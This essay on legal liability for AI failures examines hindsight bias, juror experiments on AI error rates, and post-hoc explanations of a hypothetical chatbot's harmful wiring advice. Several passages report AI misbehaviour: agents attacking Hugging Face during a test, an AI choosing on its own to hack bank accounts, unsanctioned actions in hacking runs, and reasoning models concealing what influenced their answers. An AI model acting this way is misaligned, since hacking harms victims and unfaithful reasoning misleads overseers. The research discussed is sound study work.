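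Even investigators invited by a company may not get complete records at first. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test (METR 2026). METR noted in its second report that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the investigators back in mid-August to study a fuller set of transcripts, which METR welcomed. An injured person would usually have to obtain such records through a court, from a company with a reason to resist.

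Regulators can lack the necessary detail too. KFF notes that the federal agency that runs Medicare doesn't collect denial figures by type of service, although it is testing a more detailed system. The inspector general's study of 19 insurers shows that a public body can get such figures by asking for them.

In the chatbot case, the man's lawyer should ask how many conversations were about electrical work, as well as the total, because the risk was 100 times higher in the 10 million conversations about electrical work than across all one billion.

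The lawyer should also ask how the company looked for failures, because a count of complaints misses injured users who never complained. The court could check the count by having electricians grade a random sample of the electrical conversations, but at one injury per 100,000 conversations, they would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one answer that hurt somebody. It would be cheaper to have software search all 10 million for advice about wall switches and have the electricians read the results.

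## Experiments on how jurors use AI error rates

Suppose the court obtains a reliable failure rate, and the jury hears it along with the man's transcript. The nearest evidence on how jurors would use it comes from experiments about radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. Hospitals already use AI programs to check the same scans, so a radiologist may have to explain to a jury why they missed something the AI found.

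### When an AI finds what a doctor missed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors in a malpractice case. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about a radiologist who missed a cancer in the chest of a patient whose treatment was delayed and who later died. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, which is the legal question of breach. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the share of participants who sided with the patient in each version.

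| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% stated | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; false discovery rate of 50% stated | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, jurors found against the radiologist much more often when the AI had detected the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, findings did not clearly differ from those without AI. Telling jurors the AI's false discovery rate cut findings against the radiologist by 24 percentage points, to about the level without AI, and telling them its false omission rate cut them by 16 points.

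In the cancer case the reductions were only about 6 and 7 points, and neither was statistically significant. The rates may still have had an effect. Each cancer group had about 136 people, so the result for the false discovery rate is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 16 points to an increase of about 5. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

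### What the two rates mean

The false discovery rate is the share of scans flagged by the AI as abnormal that are normal. At 50%, half of the flagged scans are normal. The false omission rate is the share of scans passed by the AI as normal that contain an abnormality. At 1%, one in every 100 passed scans contains an abnormality. The two rates have different denominators, and neither is the share of abnormalities that the AI misses.

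Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a brain bleed. The AI flags 200 scans, 100 of which show a bleed, and clears the other 9,800, 100 of which also contain a bleed. Its false discovery rate is 50% and its false omission rate is about 1%, but it misses half of all bleeds. A juror who hears only the 1% figure could easily think the AI hardly ever misses a bleed.

In this example, a flag from the AI raises a patient's chance of having a bleed from 2% to 50%. That is a strong reason to look at the scan again, so a juror might reasonably expect more care from a radiologist who saw the flag, even knowing that half of all flags are false. An all-clear lowers the chance only from 2% to 1%, which is a fairly weak excuse for missing a bleed, though it would be a better one if bleeds were more common among these patients. The error rates made participants less likely to find against the radiologist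 in both situations, which doesn't prove that their judgments became more accurate.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think "AI is magic" and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. He and his colleagues suggest that reminding jurors that AI is imperfect may make them more forgiving of human error too. But participants may also have inferred from the error rates that the bleed may have been hard to see, since an AI whose all-clears are 99% reliable missed it too.

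Bernstein and colleagues tested only one value for each rate, so their results can't separate these explanations. Repeating the experiment with a false discovery rate of 5% could separate them. If any reminder of error makes jurors more lenient, telling them that rate should also help the radiologist. If jurors pay attention to the number, it should help much less, or even hurt, because the radiologist overruled an alarm that is right 19 times out of 20.

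The AI's mistakes also have a different legal role in these cases. The radiologist didn't build the AI and can cite its unreliability as a reason for having disagreed with it, while the home-repair company would be reporting the error rate of its own product. Jurors who hear that the chatbot fails once in 10 million conversations might decide that nobody could have expected this accident, or that the company knew people would get hurt. An experiment with a doctor as the defendant can't show which reaction is more common.

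### What the defendant did before the harm

The same research team then tested whether the radiologist's working method matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

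In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not study the reasons for this difference. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, which seems odd because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. A simpler possibility is that two readings are more careful than one. Participants may also have valued the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, but the experiment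 can't separate this from the extra reading. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed.

These participants saw no error rate, yet the extra reading reduced findings against the radiologist by about 22 points, nearly as much as the false discovery rate did in the earlier study. Records of careful checks before release might help a developer as much as a low failure rate, though no one in this experiment judged a developer.

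Jurors' harsher judgment of doctors who overrule an AI also appears outside radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Among 1,202 American adults, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when following the AI's advice and 5.03 when going against it.

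The experiment also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors were more lenient overall than the laypeople, but they too gave a lower rating to a colleague who rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care (5.31) than to one who accepted it (6.03).

### Why one case can outweigh a rate

Jurors in the chatbot case would hear a failure rate and meet a man with a broken hip. Psychologists have long known that people generalize too readily from a vivid example. In experiments published in 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The interview influenced viewers' opinions of prison guards in general, even when they had learned that this guard was far from typical.

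People also tend to pay more attention to the number of victims than to the size of the group they come from, a mistake psychologists call denominator neglect. Kimihiko Yamagishi showed this in 1997 by asking people to rate the danger of various causes of death. They rated a disease that killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that killed 24.14 out of every 100, even though the second is nearly twice as deadly (24.14% against 12.86%).

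Both sides in the chatbot case can exploit this with the same facts. The man's lawyer can say that the chatbot hurts about 100 people a year, and the company can say that it gives a harmful answer in 0.00001% of conversations. If denominator neglect works in court as it did in Yamagishi's study, the lawyer's version will sound worse. A judge who wants jurors to understand the risk could have them hear both the number of injuries and the number of conversations, although Yamagishi's participants saw both numbers and still misjudged the risk.

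People may also generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported in 2023 that people were more likely to expect other algorithms to fail after one government algorithm made a mistake than to expect other officials to fail after one official did. They attributed this to a belief that AI systems are much alike. That belief is partly correct for two conversations with the same chatbot, because the same model produces both answers. But the jurors in the man's case could wrongly assume that everyone who asked about a ceiling light got the same bad advice.

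### When mock jurors set statistics aside

Jurors are often reluctant to base a verdict on statistics at all. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with an imaginary lawsuit in which a bus killed a woman's dog and she couldn't tell which company owned the bus. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on that road. Others learned that an attendant at a weighing station had recorded a blue bus on the road, but that his records were wrong 20% of the time.

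Both groups put the chance that a blue bus had hit the dog at about 80%, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second. This result, known as the Wells effect, shows that jurors' verdicts don't depend only on their probability estimates.

Wells thought participants wanted evidence whose truth depended on what had happened. If a gray bus hit the dog, the attendant's record was wrong, but blue buses still made up 80% of the traffic. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé offered another explanation in 1999. In their experiments, people were less willing to hold the Blue Bus Company liable when they could easily imagine that a gray bus had done it, even though their estimate of the probability was the same.

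This second explanation matters here because jurors who have read one harmful answer may find it hard to imagine the harmless ones. The company could show them 20 other answers that the chatbot gave to the man's question, each telling the user to cut the power at the breaker. If imagination matters as much as Niedermeier and colleagues found, those answers might influence the jury more than a percentage would. However, their participants had to decide which bus hit the dog, and nobody in the chatbot case disputes which system gave the answer, so it is an open question whether the same method affects judgments about breach.

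A bare percentage changed many verdicts in Bernstein's experiment, but this need not contradict the Wells effect. The false discovery rate described the reliability of a particular alarm about a particular scan, so it resembled the attendant's 20% error rate. It also gave participants a reason to doubt the case against the defendant, while the bus traffic was the whole case against the Blue Bus Company. People may be more comfortable using a statistic to excuse someone than to find someone liable.

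The chatbot's failure rate is closer to the bus traffic, because it would be the same whatever happened to this man. Jurors might therefore disregard it when either side relies on it. The Wells effect is a more obvious danger for a plaintiff who has lost his transcript and must use statistics to show that the chatbot gave him bad advice. The man with the broken hip has his transcript, so the rate matters mainly as evidence of what the company should have expected.

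Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) found that some evidence, such as testimony from a witness who proved unreliable under questioning, changed verdicts without changing people's estimates of the probability. An experiment on AI error rates should therefore ask jurors for a probability as well as a verdict. Otherwise, if an error rate made jurors more lenient, researchers could not tell whether it had corrected an exaggerated estimate of the risk or just made a finding of liability feel unfair.

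### Who gets the blame when an AI causes harm

A few experiments have included questions about the people who build AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

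The first experiment, with 50 people, involved only a user and the AI. The user asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking on its own. Participants' average foreseeability ratings were 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. They also blamed the AI more.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added the developer. In one version, a malicious user ordered the AI to break into the accounts, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors despite discovering in testing that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other version, the AI chose hacking without being told to, the user left it unsupervised, and the developer had not done enough security testing.

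| Version | Party | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| | AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 |
| | Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| AI chose hacking | User | 38.1 | 36.4 | 25.1 |
| | AI | 73.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
| | Developer | 81.8 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

Participants thought the developer who had skipped tests was less able to foresee the harm than the one who had seen the danger and ignored it, but they blamed the two about equally. This offers some reassurance that liability won't reward companies for not testing. However, the versions also differed in what the user asked for and in who chose to hack, which may have affected the comparison.

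The ratings don't show what participants meant by foreseeability. Carro and Lagnado suspect they meant that some harm could be expected, rather than this particular hack by this particular user. If so, participants chose the broad description of the risk without any lawyer urging it. The wording of the story may also have encouraged this choice. In the version where the AI chose hacking, participants read that experts thought proper testing could have anticipated the failure, a claim experts find easier to make after an accident.

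People can also blame the user of a machine rather than its makers. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery had 30 people read 16 reports of crashes in which a partly self-driving car had told its driver to take over. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), their average answer was 12.5. The average was also 12.5 when another 30 people chose between the driver and the AI's developers, and 15.4 when a third group chose between the driver and the company.

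The reports varied in how much chance the driver had to react. Some drivers had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, while others had only moments. The average was on the driver's side of the scale in every report. Another 35 people answered separate questions about blame, legal liability and proximate cause, and their answers followed the same pattern.

Avery then had 130 people judge a bail decision. An adviser had recommended $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge followed the recommendation. The court later dropped the charges, and researchers suspected racial bias. When the adviser was an AI, participants put more of the fault on the judge, averaging 37.6 on a scale where 50 meant equal fault. When the adviser was a human expert, the average was 46.8, which was not clearly different from an even split. Avery argues that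 people hesitate to fault a machine because they don't think it has a moral sense, but the evidence for this is a weak correlation.

These results seem to conflict with the heavy blame that Carro and Lagnado's participants put on the developer. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Avery's main scale made people divide the fault between two parties, so a score of 12 means that the driver was much more at fault than the developers, not that the developers did nothing wrong. Carro and Lagnado let people give everyone a high score. The stories also differed, because Avery's participants read that the car's AI had performed well in testing and on the road, while Carro and Lagnado described a developer who had ignored test results or skipped testing. People seem ready to blame a developer when they know of something specific it did wrong.

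The chatbot company could benefit from the pattern Avery found, because the chatbot only gave advice and the man did the work. Its lawyer might say that he should have tested the cable before touching it. The man's lawyer would be wise to describe a specific safeguard that the company left out, rather than rely on the bad answer alone. Avery also reports that explaining why drivers and judges perform badly after a handoff may partly correct people's tendency to blame them. Jurors might similarly need to hear why people trust a chatbot that sounds confident.

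### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares judgments of an AI developer before and after a harm. In both radiology studies every participant knew about the missed diagnosis, and in Carro and Lagnado's stories the money was already gone. Tacconelli and colleagues kept the harm the same in every version because a malpractice suit presupposes an injury. That is a sensible way to study what doctors gain by following an AI, but without a no-injury group it can't show how much the injury itself affected the ratings.

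In the brain bleed case, the AI's flag raised findings against the radiologist by about 17 points. Some of that increase may be a fair response to a real warning, since the flag existed before the patient came to harm. A comparison group that judged the radiologist's reading of the scan without knowing whether there was a bleed would help show how much of the increase was hindsight bias. If the flag also raised that group's findings of carelessness by 17 points, it would have made verdicts harsher without adding to hindsight bias. If it raised them by only 5, the other 12 points would have come from knowing that the flag was right.

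Researchers would need four groups to compare the chatbot company with the publisher of a printed repair manual. For each defendant, one group would judge from before the injury and one from after. The researchers might need about 780 people per group, or about 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a hindsight gap that is 10 points wider for the chatbot. Bernstein and colleagues had about 130 per group. Testing whether a stated failure rate reduces the extra gap by 10 points would take eight groups and about 12,500 people.

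## Experiments on explanation, chance and hindsight

After an accident, people may think it was foreseeable because they can explain it. If hindsight bias works this way, a failure that looks random or mysterious should produce less of it. That would contradict the suspicion that these features of AI make the bias worse. Psychologists have tested the role of explanation with stories about battles, floods and traffic accidents. None of the experiments below involved AI, so they apply to the chatbot case only by analogy.

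### When chance decides the outcome

In 1991, David Wasserman, Richard Lempert and Reid Hastie reused Fischhoff's story of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Some participants learned only who had won. Others also read a cause, either the tight discipline of the commander's troops or a sudden downpour in the middle of the dry season. Learning the outcome raised estimates of its probability about equally in the discipline group and the group that read no cause, but did not raise them in the downpour group.

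A likely reason is that an unexpected downpour could have helped either army, so it doesn't make the actual winner look like the probable one. The chatbot company could likewise say that its software drew the word "switch" by chance when it would nearly always have drawn "breaker", and that nobody could have known which word this man would get.

The flood in Kneer and Skoczeń's story about the farmer also came from a downpour that nobody saw coming, yet reading about it still made a flood seem more likely. This downpour could only make a flood more likely, and the story had already mentioned that the nearby river flooded two years earlier. Chance explained why the flood came that night, but the river explained why there could be a flood at all. (The participants who read of no flood learned that the river stayed low all season, so part of the gap may come from them lowering their estimates.)

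The man's lawyer could present the chatbot's answer as the second kind of accident. The lawyer could agree that the software picked the word at random and then ask why a home-repair chatbot gave "switch" any chance of appearing.

Mark Kelman, David Fallas and Hilary Folger reported a similar distinction in 1998. When people could easily calculate the earlier probability of an outcome, learning what had happened did not change their estimates. People revised their estimates when they could not work out the probability, or when they learned that the result came from a hidden feature of the situation and not just from chance. Kelman and colleagues concluded that such revisions may often be rational.

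After rolling a six with a fair die, people still think the chance of a six was one in six. But if the die might have a hidden weight, the six is a reason to suspect one. A language model is more like the second die, because nobody can fully inspect how training set its odds. Jurors who hear that its answer was random may therefore still suspect a hidden fault. As the earlier calculations showed, one injury in a billion conversations is hardly any evidence of such a fault, but jurors may not realize this.

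They may also dislike the idea that the injury was bad luck. Roese and Vohs report that people find it threatening to think that many outcomes depend on chance, and that those with a greater need for control or certainty show more hindsight bias. People even prefer to pick their own lottery numbers, although this doesn't improve their odds.

### How an explanation makes an outcome look likely

Steffen Nestler, Hartmut Blank and Gernot von Collani developed these ideas into the causal-model theory of hindsight bias in 2008. According to the theory, people who learn of an outcome first search the story and their own memory for possible causes, then judge whether any of these causes explains what happened. If one does, the outcome starts to look inevitable.

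The theory predicts that people will show little bias if they have nothing to build an explanation from. Fischhoff's account of the war contained many possible causes, such as the weather and the size of the armies, so Jennelle Yopchick and Nancy Kim (2012) wrote much shorter stories. One described a battle between two peoples in a single sentence. Some students also read a fact that could explain the victory, that the winners had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles. Others read a fact irrelevant to the victory, that the winners had begun the day by traveling west in 90% of earlier battles. Yopchick and Kim asked the students to answer as if they knew neither the outcome nor the extra fact. The table gives the average results for four stories of this kind, with 25 students in each of the six groups.

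| What students read besides the event | Estimate without the outcome | Estimate with the outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.2% | 53.7% | 0.5 points |
| An irrelevant fact | 48.4% | 55.2% | 6.8 points |
| A fact that could explain the outcome | 60.3% | 68.8% | 8.5 points |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and Yopchick and Kim concluded that people need a plausible cause to show the bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the difference with a useful explanation was only 1.7 points larger than the difference with an irrelevant fact, and groups of 25 are much too small to reliably detect a gap that size. In their second experiment, the outcome alone raised estimates by 7.6 points. This increase was not significant either, but it was about as large as the effect they had attributed to explanation.

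The useful fact also raised estimates by about 7 points among students who did not know the outcome. This increase shows how hard people find it to ignore a relevant fact, but it is not hindsight bias. In the chatbot case, an engineer might testify that the model learned from repair guides with bad wiring advice. If the company could have known this before the accident, jurors should think the chatbot was riskier. Only a further increase caused by learning about the man's fall could be hindsight bias, and even part of that might be reasonable.

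Imagining how things could have gone differently can weaken or strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs distinguish between imagining another outcome and imagining another cause. A juror who thinks "the chatbot could easily have said breaker" will probably find the bad answer less inevitable. But one who thinks "if only the company had tested wiring questions, this wouldn't have happened" has found a satisfying explanation, which tends to increase the bias. Negligence law encourages the second kind of thought, because the plaintiff normally has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken.

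Hindsight bias also depends on how easily explanations come to mind. In the experiments in *When debiasing backfires*, people listed either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten showed more than usual, presumably because they struggled to think of ten and concluded that there were few. A company lawyer who asked jurors to think of ten other answers the chatbot could have given might therefore hurt his own case. Showing them harmless answers the chatbot actually gave should be less risky, because they wouldn't have to think of any themselves.

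### Surprising failures

A surprising outcome can either increase or reduce hindsight bias. Work by Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky in 1997 is part of the evidence that a very surprising outcome can reverse the bias, so that people think the event was less likely than they would have thought if they hadn't known it happened. In 2003, Mark Pezzo proposed that surprise makes people look for an explanation. If they find a good one, the surprise fades and hindsight bias follows, but otherwise the bias may disappear or reverse.

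Yopchick and Kim's second experiment fits this account. They kept the fact about the disciplined army but changed the ending so that this army lost. Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of defeat at 56.0%, while those who knew it said 39.3%. This 16.7-point reversal of hindsight bias was about twice as large as the ordinary bias in their first experiment, and it appeared in three of the four stories.

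The losing army's discipline had given students a reason to expect a victory, but a chatbot's opacity gives jurors no particular reason to expect a safe answer. A strong test record might give them one. If jurors hear that the chatbot answered thousands of wiring questions correctly and that nobody knows why it failed on this one, they may conclude that no one could have foreseen the failure. They could even underestimate the risk that existed before the failure, an error in the company's favor.

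This surprise might not last through a trial. The man's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for an explanation, and once he finds a convincing one, the jurors' initial surprise could strengthen the bias. Jurors who first wondered how a home-repair chatbot could make such a mistake may come to feel they understand it completely.

The company's engineers may react differently from the jurors. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, because this protects them from blame. Bystanders are more likely to say they knew it would happen. In a 1991 study, workers who lost their jobs found the layoffs less foreseeable in hindsight. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. On this account, engineers and jurors might both be sincere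 when the engineers call the chatbot's answer unforeseeable and the jurors find it obvious, and neither reaction would show what the risk had been.

### Animations and step-by-step reconstructions

Lawyers can also explain an accident by showing jurors how it unfolded. Neal Roese and four colleagues tested the effect of this in *The Propensity Effect* (2006), using computer animations of two highway accidents. A company had made the animations for real court cases. In one, a car pulled out to pass a truck and hit an oncoming truck, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*. Some of the 117 students watched the animations and others read descriptions with diagrams. In each format, some students learned about the crash and others saw or read only what came before it. Those who knew about the crash had to disregard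 that knowledge and estimate how likely the crash had been.

Learning about the crash raised estimates in both formats, but the increase was more than twice as large with animations. People who saw the animation only up to the moment just before the collision thought a crash was even more likely than those who had watched it happen (Jarrett, 2006, *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court*). Roese and his colleagues called this the propensity effect. It seems to come from watching something move towards an obvious end, like a ball heading for a window, and it did not appear with diagrams or when the animation stopped earlier.

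Here foresight estimates exceeded hindsight ones, the reverse of hindsight bias. This doesn't show that animations are safe to use in court, because both groups of viewers may have overestimated the danger, and nobody knows how likely the crashes were. The study was also small for the number of versions it compared.

These results are only a rough guide to a reconstruction of an AI run. An agent's log is a list of separate steps that jurors can read at their own pace, so it is more like a series of photographs than a film. *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) found no propensity effect when people paged through still photos of the same traffic situations. But a video of an agent's cursor moving towards a delete button might well produce one, as might a replay that shows a chatbot's answer word by word. A juror who sees "turn off the" on the screen may feel sure that "switch" is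 next, even if its chance at that point was 1 in 150.

A written log could still increase ordinary hindsight bias. In 2010, Miceli and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when people read about events in the order they happened, and weaker when the order was random. A log presents its steps in order, which makes each step look like the cause of the next. Jurors also don't see the runs in which the agent took the same first steps and then stopped. A replay of the UK institute's worst hacking run, for example, would leave out the 112 runs without any unsanctioned action.

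A reconstruction can also lead jurors to judge the wrong moment. Once an agent has stolen a password and logged in to somebody's server, further harm may be quite likely. That probability is relevant to whether the company should have been watching and stopped the run. But to decide whether the company was careless to release the agent six months earlier, jurors need the probability of harm at release.

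*Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011) argues that visual reconstructions increase hindsight bias because they make events clearer while hiding gaps in the data. *Hindsight bias and law* (Giroux, Coburn and colleagues, 2016) also identifies visual evidence as a possible source of the bias. Meuer (2022) notes that reading a biased account of an event can make people more biased too. An AI company's post-accident report that sets out the warning signs in neat order could therefore influence a jury before the lawyers argue the case.

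### Seeing a tumor after someone points it out

Radiologists have long faced this problem. A small tumor can be hard to find in an X-ray, but even a layperson may see it easily once somebody points to it. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016), wrote that it is hard to convince jurors who can see the abnormality themselves that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it.

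In a 1993 study that Brady cites, doctors reviewed older mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. The doctors identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know about the later findings, and in 75% when they did.

The second figure could be right, because many of the extra signs may really have been in the images, but it would be a poor standard for judging a radiologist who had to read them without that knowledge. It also shows why a court can't rely on expertise alone to prevent hindsight bias. Brady warns that knowing the outcome often influences expert witnesses' judgments of whether a reasonable radiologist would have found an abnormality. A Wisconsin appeals court addressed this by asking whether the radiologist had used reasonable care, since a careful reader can still miss something that looks obvious later.

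The man's answer did not exist until he asked his question, so the chatbot company never had an equivalent of the X-ray. At most, it had records such as test results or complaints that mentioned wall switches. An expert who knows how the man got hurt can find these in minutes. A fairer test would copy the blind review of the mammograms. Engineers unaware of the accident could read the company's pre-accident records and list the problems they would have fixed first. If most of them put wall switches near the top, the warning was probably clear at the time.

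### Predictions for an AI failure

These experiments suggest that the same chatbot answer could produce more or less hindsight bias depending on how the parties explain it.

| What the jury hears about the answer | Closest evidence | Predicted hindsight bias |
|---|---|---|
| It was an unlucky draw from known odds | The battle decided by a downpour, and probabilities people could calculate | Little or none |
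| Nobody knows why it happened | Short stories with an outcome but no cause | Small, unless jurors supply their own explanation |
| Nobody knows why, and the chatbot had passed thousands of similar tests | The disciplined army that lost | Possibly reversed |
| The model learned it from bad repair guides | The disciplined army that won | Larger |

Randomness and opacity therefore should not increase hindsight bias by themselves. The risk arises when somebody offers a simple explanation after the accident, accurate or not. Opacity may make this easier, because the company can't easily disprove a plausible explanation of a system it doesn't understand. Jurors can also come up with their own explanation. Fischhoff's students showed the bias even though nobody had explained the outcome to them, and a trial gives jurors many more details to work with than the students got from a 150-word account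 of a war.

Applying findings about battles to chatbots requires extrapolation. The rain in the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas was outside anyone's control, whereas the company chose to sell software that picks words at random. Jurors may treat that randomness as part of the product, and an unlucky draw as a defect in it. The probabilities also differ enormously. The 8.5-point increase in Yopchick and Kim's first experiment started from an estimate of about 60%, so it is weak evidence of how people would revise a risk of 1 in 10 million. Most of these experiments also asked individuals for a probability, while a jury discusses the evidence and decides whether there was a breach.

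Less hindsight bias would not necessarily mean fewer verdicts against the company. Jurors could accept that nobody could have predicted the wall-switch answer and still think the company was careless to let people get advice about live cables from a system that nobody can fully explain.

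## Explaining an AI failure after it has happened

In the chatbot case, both sides' experts will try to explain why the model wrote "switch". They can offer only a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that somebody constructs after seeing the output. Research on hindsight bias suggests that a convincing cause tends to make an accident look inevitable, but the explanation may be wrong. Even a correct explanation may depend on a method that didn't exist before the accident, or on looking for something nobody had a reason to look for.

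### How experts construct an explanation

One approach is to trace the calculation inside the model. A language model produces a huge number of intermediate values, called activations, as it computes each token. Researchers can use a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to break these down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as sarcasm. If a feature was unusually active when the chatbot answered the man, an expert can turn it up or down and see whether the bad advice becomes more or less common. A change would show that the feature contributed to the answer. To show that the feature could have predicted the answer, the expert would also need evidence that someone unaware of the accident would have picked it out, and that it is rarely so active when the chatbot gives good advice.

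An expert can also change parts of the question. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice in 10% of replays, but in only 0.1% when the expert deletes the man's remark about turning off the wall switch. The remark seems responsible for most of the risk. But meaningless changes can have large effects too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added a few random tokens to the end of eight questions and put them to models they had trained to misbehave. On a 100-point scale, the harmfulness scores for the same question spanned more than 50 points on average. Deleting almost any words from the man's question might therefore have changed the answer. A better test is whether similar remarks raise the risk in many questions the expert hasn't tried yet.

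Other methods search the training data for the cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the adjustments that a training example would make to a model's parameters with the adjustments associated with a harmful output. If the two sets of adjustments point in the same direction, the example may have contributed to the output. The comparison starts from the harmful output, so a developer can't make it until somebody has seen or imagined such an output.

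Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest explanation for jurors to follow. They might read that the user has turned off the switch, that the light therefore has no power, and that it is safe to touch the wires. The reasoning could have served as a warning if a monitoring program would have caught it before the man saw the answer, without also blocking many good answers. Otherwise, it explains the answer only to people who already know the answer was dangerous.

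Finally, the company can write an incident report that combines its logs, emails and test results. The writer already knows that the accident happened, so a court that wants evidence that the company could have predicted it would need the original, dated records, including warnings about other problems that never hurt anyone.

### How reliable the explanations are

A model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned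 the hints less than 2% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were also longer than the faithful ones, which could mislead jurors who take detail as a sign of honesty.

Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges the hints. Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with published parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the user's own suggestion had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. These rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

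Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models suppress the information, though a short answer also has less room for it. If the company's records contain only what the chatbot showed the man, a court may not see the most informative part of the model's output.

In these experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced the answer because they had planted it. Nobody planted anything in the man's question, so a jury couldn't tell whether the chatbot's reasoning was faithful.

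Tracing a model's internal calculations avoids relying on what the model writes, but the results are often incomplete. Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even an explanation that satisfies an expert may not be the only one that fits the evidence.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that a network's behavior can have many incompatible explanations. They exhaustively searched a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, whose only task was to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each do the whole task perfectly. Each part had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. This gave more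 than 45,000 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. In a larger set of experiments, no network had exactly one explanation of this kind.

Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the problem might be smaller in a language model, which learns many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why. They also point out that an explanation that isn't unique can still be useful if it predicts what the model will do.

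A court could apply that standard to competing experts. The man's expert might blame the training data while the company's expert blames his odd wording, and both accounts might fit the transcript. The judge could ask each expert to predict how the chatbot will answer 100 new questions, then put those questions to the chatbot. The expert who predicts more accurately probably has the better explanation, but this wouldn't show that anyone could have come up with that explanation before the accident.

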